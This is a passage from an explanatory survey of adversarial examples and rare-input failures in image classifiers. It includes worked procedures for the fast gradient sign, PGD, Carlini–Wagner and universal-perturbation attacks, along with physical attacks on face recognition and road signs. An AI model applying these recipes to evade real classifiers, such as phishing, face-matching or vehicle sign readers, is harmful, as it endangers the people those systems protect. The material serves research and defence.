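# Adversarial attacks on deployed vision models, and their failures on rare inputs

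## How a classifier can be right on average and still fail

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as stop sign or speed limit, or harmless mole or melanoma. Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running the program on labelled examples. Public agencies use classifiers to match faces with identity documents, carmakers use them to read road signs, and security firms use them to spot fraudulent web pages.

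Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly, which often exceeds 90% on ordinary photographs. A model this accurate can still have two serious weaknesses. First, someone may change the model's answer by deliberately altering a picture so slightly that a person still sees what it is. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Second, the model may mislabel things that its training pictures hardly covered, such as a flooded road or a sign half buried in snow, even when no one has altered the picture.

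### From pixels to a loss

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue brightness values from 0 to 255. Software commonly shrinks a photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Much of the research uses smaller pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 10 classes, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet, the other standard collection, has 1,000 classes of full-sized photographs.

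The network multiplies these numbers by its adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step. It repeats this through many layers to produce one score per class. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a toy model with three classes gives "stop" a score of 2.0, "give way" 1.0 and "speed limit" 0.1. The probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the model's answer is "stop".

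A loss measures how bad that answer is, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss here is 0.42 if the sign is a stop sign and 2.32 if it is a speed limit sign. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number used to compute it changes. During training, software repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, working through the whole training set. Standard training does this with unaltered images to minimise the average loss.

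An attacker can hold a classifier's weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that raising the red value of a single pixel shifts the output probabilities a little. The attacker uses the gradient to search for a combination of small pixel changes that lowers the probability of the correct class or raises the probability of a chosen wrong one.

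### How large a "small" change is

An attacker's changes to an image form a list, δ, with one entry per pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 150,528 values, each by at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale, or about 3% of the brightness range. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. On a CIFAR-10 image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows changing one value by half the full range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard,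 adopted standard budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. Researchers had settled on these values because a picture's correct label should stay the same under any change within them.

A change of 8/255 looks to a person like faint grain, if they notice it at all. How often people notice it depends a good deal on how they view the images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They caught 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, and some of those catches must have been guesses, since they also misjudged clean images. Changes are easier to spot when the images are side by side. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people rate pairs of original and altered images. For budgets from 1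 to 8 steps, the average rating fell between "imperceptible" and "perceptible but not annoying", but it rose well above that at 16 and 32. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest changes but detected changes of 4 and 8 steps with some consistency. So a change of 8/255 is near the limit of what an alert viewer can notice, rather than invisible.

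The content of the change also slightly influences people. Veerabadran and colleagues showed volunteers two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. At budgets between 2 and 16 steps, volunteers chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This is a small bias in a forced choice between near-identical pictures, whereas the same kind of change flips a network's answer.

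### Three error rates for one model

The invented figures below describe a road-sign classifier and a test set of 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show signs partly covered by snow.

| Test | Images | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs, unaltered | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| All photographs, each altered within the budget ε | 10,000 | 9,400 | 94% |
| Snow-covered signs only, unaltered | 100 | 60 | 60% |

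All three rows describe the same weights. In symbols, with *f* for the model, *L* for the loss, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label, the corresponding average losses are:

- usual distribution: the average of L(f(x), y) over all images;
- under attack: the average, over all images, of the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over every x′ within ε of x;
- rare group: the average of L(f(x), y) over the images in that group alone.

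In the ordinary test, x′ is always the photograph itself, so the test gives no information about performance under attack. The snow-covered signs are included but make up only 1% of the test. Their 60 errors account for 0.6 of the 3 percentage points of error, so fixing them all would lower the overall error only to 2.4%.

Real models show gaps of this size. In RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10, a network with standard training classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 0.00% under attack (its robust accuracy).

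Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change to a large network's input, so testers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might have caused more errors, so measured robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, is an upper bound on the true figure. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the previous ones failed to make the model misclassify. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, then 73.10% when testers tried a different attack.

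Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give the standard demonstration of failure on rare groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The bird images were composites, but the same thing happened with real photographs of celebrities. A model was trained to sort faces by hair colour on 162,770 images, of which 1,387 showed blond men. It scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, but they often misclassified new images from the rare groups.

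Somebody had named the groups before these experiments began, an advantage that developers in the field often lack. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy among the listed groups, so this measure leaves out the accuracy of any group that nobody thought to list.

### Who the attacker is

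Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Researchers state this in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or, in a "targeted" attack, a particular one. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing from the opposite error. Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. Poisoning, which changes the training data, requires different defences.

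*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, sets standard terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send in images and read the answers. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the network's design but not its weights. An attacker without access can also compute an adversarial example on their own model and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works more often than one might expect.

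Carlini and colleagues argue that models should be tested against attackers with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, even though such access is often unrealistic for a commercial product. They rely on a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century: a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how it works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the converse does not hold.

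The budget ε is more open to criticism. A person who wants a car to misread a sign can put stickers on it and has no reason to keep the change to each pixel within 8/255. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the example of an uploader who may rotate an image to get past a copyright filter. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails even this narrow, well-defined test will almost certainly fail broader ones. That seems right, and it makes the test good for exposing weakness but poor for certifying robustness. It also means that results from different threat models do not belong in one ranking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that operate machines, makes this point about attack success rates, since the rate for a planted backdoor and the rate for a printed patch measure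 different risks.

### What "long tail" means

The long tail is the set of individually rare situations that together make up a real share of what a system meets. Each one is an edge case. Writers use the phrase for at least three different things.

Some classes are rare. A wildlife camera may take 100,000 pictures of deer and only a dozen of lynx, so a model trained on them has few examples of lynx to learn from.

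In rare conditions such as fog, heavy snow or low sun on the lens, a familiar object produces unfamiliar pixel values. Benchmarks imitate these conditions with artificial blur, noise and weather, and average the score over types and strengths of corruption instead of using the worst case. The standard network that scored 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images drops to 73.46% on RobustBench's set of common corruptions.

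Some combinations of common things are also rare, like the waterbird on land. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which can appear tilted, half hidden, on LED panels, on a T-shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. A road scene with ten features that each take ten everyday values has ten billion possible versions, and no training set will hold more than a small fraction of them. More lynx photographs would help with lynxes, and simulated fog may help with fog, but developers often do not know which combinations to collect.

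All of these can produce distribution shift, a difference between the images a model trained on and those it meets in use.

### The model and the system around it

A classifier is only one part of a deployed system. In a car, a camera first captures the scene at an angle, distance and exposure that an attacker does not fully control. A detector then has to find the objects in the image before the classifier can label them. Vassilev and colleagues note that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, because the attacker must fool the detector on many candidate boxes of different sizes at once. Tracking software compares successive frames, so one misread frame among thirty may have no effect. Other cameras, radar or a map may also contradict the reading. Finally, decision rules use all of this information to determine whether the car brakes.

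Other models and human reviewers can catch a classifier's mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, web pages that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. It combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. A laboratory attack on the classifier alone would have poorly represented both the attacks this product faced and how well it handled them.

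But the layers can also fail when the classifier is right. If a stop sign is printed on the side of a bus, a model that labels it a stop sign is correct, but a car that brakes for it has made an error. Classifier accuracy, clean or robust, is therefore not a direct measure of a product's safety and can overstate or understate it.

### Why the two failures belong together

Hendrycks and colleagues group both problems under robustness, which they use to cover adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swan" events (rare events with extreme consequences). They suggest that research might unify the two, since a system built to withstand an adversary's worst attacks may also cope better with harmful events that happen by chance.

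Carlini and colleagues argue from the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so cannot tell the system from a perfect one. An attacker who searches for failures might find one quickly. If a capable attacker searches hard and finds none, that is good evidence that the system will not fail by chance either.

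The argument holds only for the region that the attacker searched. A sign in fog differs from the same sign in sunshine by far more than 8/255 on most pixels, so a model could resist every change within that limit and still misread the foggy sign. A successful attack also doesn't show that the failure would ever occur without an attacker. When Veerabadran and colleagues turned an adversarial perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, its effect on the networks largely vanished, even though its size was unchanged. The harm comes from a precise match between the pattern and the image, which ordinary noise is very unlikely to produce. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training against attackers also helps with fog, snow and waterbirds on land.

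## Small changes that alter a classifier's answer (2004–2017)

### Spam filters and malware detectors

The earliest attacks on learned classifiers targeted spam filters. A simple linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Suppose a message scores 3.0 and the word "meeting" has a weight of −0.8. A spammer who adds the word four times lowers the total to −0.2, and the message gets through with its advertisement unchanged. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented an automated search for such words that used one machine-learning filter to learn which additions would get a message past another. Nilesh Dalvi and others described the same weakness in linear filters that year.

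*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a method for attacking any classifier whose score has a gradient, including non-linear ones, which many researchers had hoped would be harder to evade. The classifier gives each file x a score g(x) for "malicious" and passes the file as harmless when the score is below zero. The attacker computes the gradient of g, moves x a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. If a step takes x too far from the original file, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The best-known attacks on image networks have the same structure.

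One attack made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. The image came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The attacker could change its brightness by up to 5,000 steps in total, an average of about 6 per pixel. The altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs. Deleting content could break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. When a linear version of the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past it. An attacker with no access to the detector's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

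Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because their scores were almost flat over large regions, which left the gradient close to zero and gave the attacker no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known harmless files, and evasion became much more frequent.

### The same weakness in deep image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the deep networks then taking over image recognition were just as easy to mislead, and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

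- minimise ‖r‖₂,
- subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

This problem is hard to solve directly because the label changes abruptly, with no intermediate values to measure progress. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" therefore minimises c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is small when the network gives label l a high probability. The constant c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalised. The paper uses L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, and searches over c for a small change that still makes the network give label l.

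"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network mislabels, for every image tried. The tests covered AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier; a network with about a billion weights trained on 10 million YouTube images; and several small networks for MNIST digits. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in the paper's figure "ostrich". Over 64 such images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

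Random noise did far less damage than computed changes. On MNIST, computed changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. When random noise with a typical size of 1.0 left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The authors had expected each perturbation to depend on chance details of one network's training. To test this, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and gave each network the adversarial examples computed for the others. Perturbations just large enough to fool the network they were computed for caused error rates of 5% to 8% on networks trained on the other half, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%,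 while noise of that size still caused under 3%.

Researchers also discovered transfer, meaning that a perturbation made to fool one network can fool another. A perturbation that barely crosses the first network's decision boundary often fails to cross the second's, so an attacker who cannot see the target network should use a perturbation well above the minimum size.

Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples, but suggested that they might lie in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, just as there is a fraction close to every real number. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. The bounds for its eight main layers multiply to about 790,000. A bound that large allows tiny changes to grow but does not prove that they do, and it does not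 explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, rather than too irregular. Their argument starts with a plain linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change η to the image x, the score becomes

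w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. This change is η = ε·sign(w), where w is the vector of weights. Each input's change raises the score, and the total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

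Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 inputs, and suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that the attacker may change each value by a single brightness step, 1/255:

- aligned change: 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9;
- random change: √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The random change also moves every input by one step, but a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down. Most of the effects cancel, and the remainder typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The aligned change is therefore about 388 times as effective, though nobody could tell the two apart by eye. In the toy road-sign model with scores of 2.0 for "stop", 1.0 for "give way" and 0.1 for "speed limit", adding 5.9 to the last score would raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.98.

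A deep network is not linear, but its gradient at x describes the linear function that best matches it close to x. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same recipe to this approximation and called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, the network GoogLeNet first labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, about one brightness step, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

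The paper's error rates on whole test sets were high, and most of the models were confident in their wrong answers:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

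A maxout network is a deep network built from pieces that behave linearly. These budgets are large by later standards. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps. The paper justified this by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it does not convert directly into brightness steps.

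The RBF network is the exception. It gives a class a high probability only near a stored central point, and its confidence fades with distance, so it is strongly non-linear. It still misclassified many altered digits, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions failed to produce one that both resisted attack and fitted its training data.

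Goodfellow and colleagues also tested rival ideas. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove them, but an average of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial images. The error rate was 97.5% for a model that had learned what digits look like as well as how to label them. Training on adversarial images did help, cutting the maxout network's error rate against this one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

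The linear explanation also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If errors depend on a broad direction rather than an exact point, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one network will often cause errors in another. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the RBF network was 54.3%, which is lower, as the explanation implies, but still far above the roughly 11% expected from choosing at random among the nine wrong digits.

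### Many small steps

The fast gradient sign method trusts the gradient at the original image. Once the image has moved, the gradient may point elsewhere. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient each time. The version now in general use is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
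2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often between 7 and 100 times.

*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes steps 2 to 4 as one formula, x_s = P(x_{s−1} + α·sign(∇ₓ loss)), where P projects the image back into the permitted region.

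With a budget of 8 brightness steps, a pixel whose original value is 128 can range from 120 to 136. Suppose α = 3 and the random start puts the pixel at 131. A positive gradient moves it to 134, and another would take it to 137, so the projection sets it to 136. If changes elsewhere in the image have reversed the sign of this pixel's gradient, the next step takes it down to 133, a correction the one-step attack cannot make.

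*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists the random start and the use of projection instead of clipping as the two differences between PGD and the earlier iterated attack. With an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping each value to its range, so the random start is the only difference.

The random start also let researchers check whether PGD was missing changes that would raise the loss further. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image they examined, continuing until the loss stopped rising. The runs reached similar maximum losses, which the researchers took as a sign that a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients.

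This was observed in the networks they examined, and no theorem supports it. It also depends on gradients that lead toward adversarial examples. In the flat regions that Biggio and colleagues encountered, 100,000 runs could all stall and give the same result, even with an adversarial example close by.

### Searching for the smallest change

Defensive distillation, a defence that appeared in 2015 and 2016, trains one network on the probabilities produced by another. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed why. The method made the network's class scores roughly 100 times larger. When the network turned these scores into probabilities, the results were so close to 0 or 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic often rounded the gradient of the loss to zero, so attacks that followed this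 gradient could not take a first step.

Carlini and Wagner went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, the smallest change that yields a chosen label, and built the attack on the scores themselves. For an ℓ2 measure of size they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(largest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ).

The first term is the size of the change. The second measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. In the toy model, with "speed limit" as the target, f starts at 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 and reaches zero when the "speed limit" score equals the highest other score. With κ = 0, raising the target's score further doesn't lower f, so the search then only shrinks δ. A larger κ makes the search aim for a clear lead for the target class, which requires a larger change but makes the example more likely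 to work on other networks. Such high-confidence examples, computed on an undefended network and transferred to a distilled one, provided a separate way to break distillation.

The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its correct label, while too large a value drives the search towards the target label so strongly that it misses solutions closer to the original image. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They also write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid image.

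Using scores helped even against undefended networks. The usual loss is nearly flat near the original image, where the network is confident, and steep near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured average gradients of about one millionth near the image and one half near the boundary, so no single value of c, the weight on the loss, suits both. Of the seven loss functions f they compared, the best produced changes about three times smaller than the worst.

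PGD tests whether a given budget is enough to cause an error. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes one, and the size of that change gives an estimate of the budget needed. Like measured robust accuracy, this estimate can only overstate the model's robustness. Distilled networks had looked robust under earlier attacks, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image.

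The paper also compares attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network Inception v3 had classified correctly. The figures below are success rates under the ℓ∞ measure, followed in brackets by the average size of the successful changes in brightness steps.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 100% (1.0) | 2% (16) | 0% |
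| Iterated gradient sign | 100% (1.0) | 99% (2.6) | 98% (7.7) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% (1.0) | 100% (1.5) | 100% (2.6) |

A single gradient step works as well as the most elaborate search if the attacker will accept any wrong answer. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, a single step of any length nearly always failed, but taking several steps and recomputing the gradient at each one almost always succeeded. The Carlini–Wagner search mainly reduced the size of the change further. It was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier methods, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

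Making the network give a randomly chosen wrong answer took an average change of 0.96, measured by ℓ2 distance. Spread evenly over the network's 268,203 inputs, that change is less than half a brightness step per input.

### One change for most images and several networks

All of these attacks compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one fixed pattern could alter the labels of most photographs. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and works through a set of images. Whenever adding v doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change needed to alter it, adds that change to v, and scales or clips v back to its permitted size. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough of the images.

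"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" (2017) computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and added them to 50,000 others, changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness steps. The patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on six networks. These figures include labels that were already wrong before the change, so they are not quite error rates. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet.

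A pattern computed on one network also changed between 39% and 74% of the labels on a different network, depending on the pair. The rates were highest between networks of similar design, but the pattern computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on every network tried. An attacker who has one such pattern therefore needs neither access to the target network nor a new calculation for each photograph, only the ability to add the pattern to the pixels.

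A comparison with random noise shows that the networks were not sensitive to just any disturbance. On the network CaffeNet, a universal pattern changed 85% of the labels, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size changed 10%. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) estimated that noise would have to be about ten times larger to have a similar effect on most images.

### How much the linear explanation covers

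*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". If a network behaves almost linearly around an image, as the explanation holds, one gradient step should be enough to cause a mistake, and it usually is. The explanation also predicts that harmful directions should be shared between images and between networks, and universal patterns show that many are. Carlini and Wagner tested for linearity directly by moving in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. The target's score rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled, with a correlation above 0.9 across 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

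The assumption is not literally true, though. Many modern networks consist of a vast number of linear pieces joined at their edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a straight line through the input crosses from one piece to the next. If the assumption were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece, but they were many pieces apart. The direction of the fast gradient sign method also crossed more pieces than random directions did. The two measurements are compatible because a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. A weaker version of the explanation still holds, in which the score keeps rising along the attack direction for long enough to change the answer.

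Universal patterns also vary in direction more than a single linear boundary would allow. In a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest routes from images to the boundary are all parallel, though they run in opposite directions from its two sides. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these routes for many photographs and found that they clustered in a small set of directions rather than just one. A random pattern built from the 100 leading directions changed 38% of labels, compared with 10% for ordinary noise and 85% for the optimised pattern. They also computed five universal patterns for GoogLeNet that looked similar but pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. These results do not refute linearity outright, because a linear classifier with 1,000 classes also has many boundaries. The failure of one-step attacks to reach a chosen label is similarly ambiguous, because even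 in a linear model a third class may score higher than the target.

High dimension alone does not explain why small changes fool a classifier. The product ε·m·n grows with the number of inputs only if the average weight m stays the same. A larger picture also contains more evidence for its correct class, and if a network uses the evidence from all the added pixels, the score that the attacker has to overcome grows too. For a small change to succeed, the network must also respond strongly to patterns that contribute little to the correct answer in ordinary photographs, and the linear argument does not explain why training should produce such weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their hypothesis did not account for all of the maxout network's mistakes, or for all of those it shared with other models. Later explanations focused on the patterns that networks learn from their training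 data and on the shape of the boundaries between classes.

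## Attacks on printed objects, online services and vehicles (2016–2026)

The attacks described so far changed the pixel values of digital images directly. An attacker usually cannot do this to the images inside a car or security camera, and has to change an object in front of the lens instead. Blur, noise and shifts in colour and viewing angle can then alter the pixels more than the attack does. For several years, researchers disagreed about whether any attack could work under these conditions.

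### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first systematic test of printed adversarial examples. They computed the examples for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to crop out the pictures and straighten them. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images, and the researchers did nothing to help the perturbations survive printing and photographing.

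The table gives the share of adversarial images that the network still labelled correctly, with a budget of 16 brightness steps.

| Attack | Digital file | Photograph of the print |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Several steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Several steps, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

For comparison, the network correctly classified between 71% and 80% of the photographs of unaltered prints. On average, printing did not weaken the one-step attack, but it removed most of the effect of the attack that was almost perfect on digital files. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks rely on fine relations between pixel values, which a printer and a camera disturb. Their tests with artificial distortions were consistent with this explanation. Changes of brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step examples,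 whereas blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones.

An attacker can make the one-step attack more effective by choosing which pictures to use. When the researchers kept only images that the network had confidently misclassified in digital form, accuracy on photographs of the one-step examples fell to 5.1%. The same selection did not help the attack aimed at the least likely label, where accuracy was 87.5%. Some of the prints also fooled a phone demo app, although the researchers had computed them for a different model.

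*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure as the earlier study with a newer phone, but found that printing destroyed both one-step and PGD perturbations, so the network labelled the photographs correctly. A modified attack accounted for the printer and camera by computing its loss from the network's outputs on the photographed prints, and it reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

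### Averaging over viewing conditions

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed coloured patterns on spectacle frames and wore them in front of face-recognition networks that they had trained themselves. They made large changes to a small area because a camera may not register small changes to every pixel, and an attacker does not control the background. In one test, the network identified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the photographs.

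Sharif and colleagues also had to keep the pattern printable. For each colour in the pattern, they multiplied together its distances from all the colours the printer could produce. This product is zero if the printer can match the colour, so adding these products to the quantity being minimised pushes the pattern towards printable colours. The frames suited only one wearer's face and one orientation, and they were tested with little variation in the wearers' pose, distance and lighting.

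The general answer to changing viewpoints came from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), under the name Expectation Over Transformation. Let t stand for one set of viewing conditions, such as a rotation, a distance and a level of light, and let T be the range of conditions that the attacker expects. The attacker looks for an altered object x′ that maximises

the average, over t drawn from T, of log P(target label | t(x′)),

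while keeping the change in appearance within a limit. In practice, the attacker draws a handful of random conditions, computes how the object would look under each, averages the gradients and takes a step. The next step uses a fresh draw.

The logarithm makes this average favour patterns that work consistently across viewing angles. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and another gives it 0.60 from both. The average log probabilities are about −2.31 and −0.51, so the search ranks the second pattern higher, even though the first works much better from the front.

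For solid objects, the transformation t includes rendering a 3D model, so the attacker can compute surface colours that mislead the network from many directions. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and as a turtle in 2.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to real road signs. They worried that simulated conditions would miss some physical effects, so they averaged over actual photographs of signs at different distances and angles as well as over artificial changes. A mask M confined the perturbation δ to chosen patches of the sign. The quantity they minimised was

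λ‖M·δ‖ + printability penalty + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

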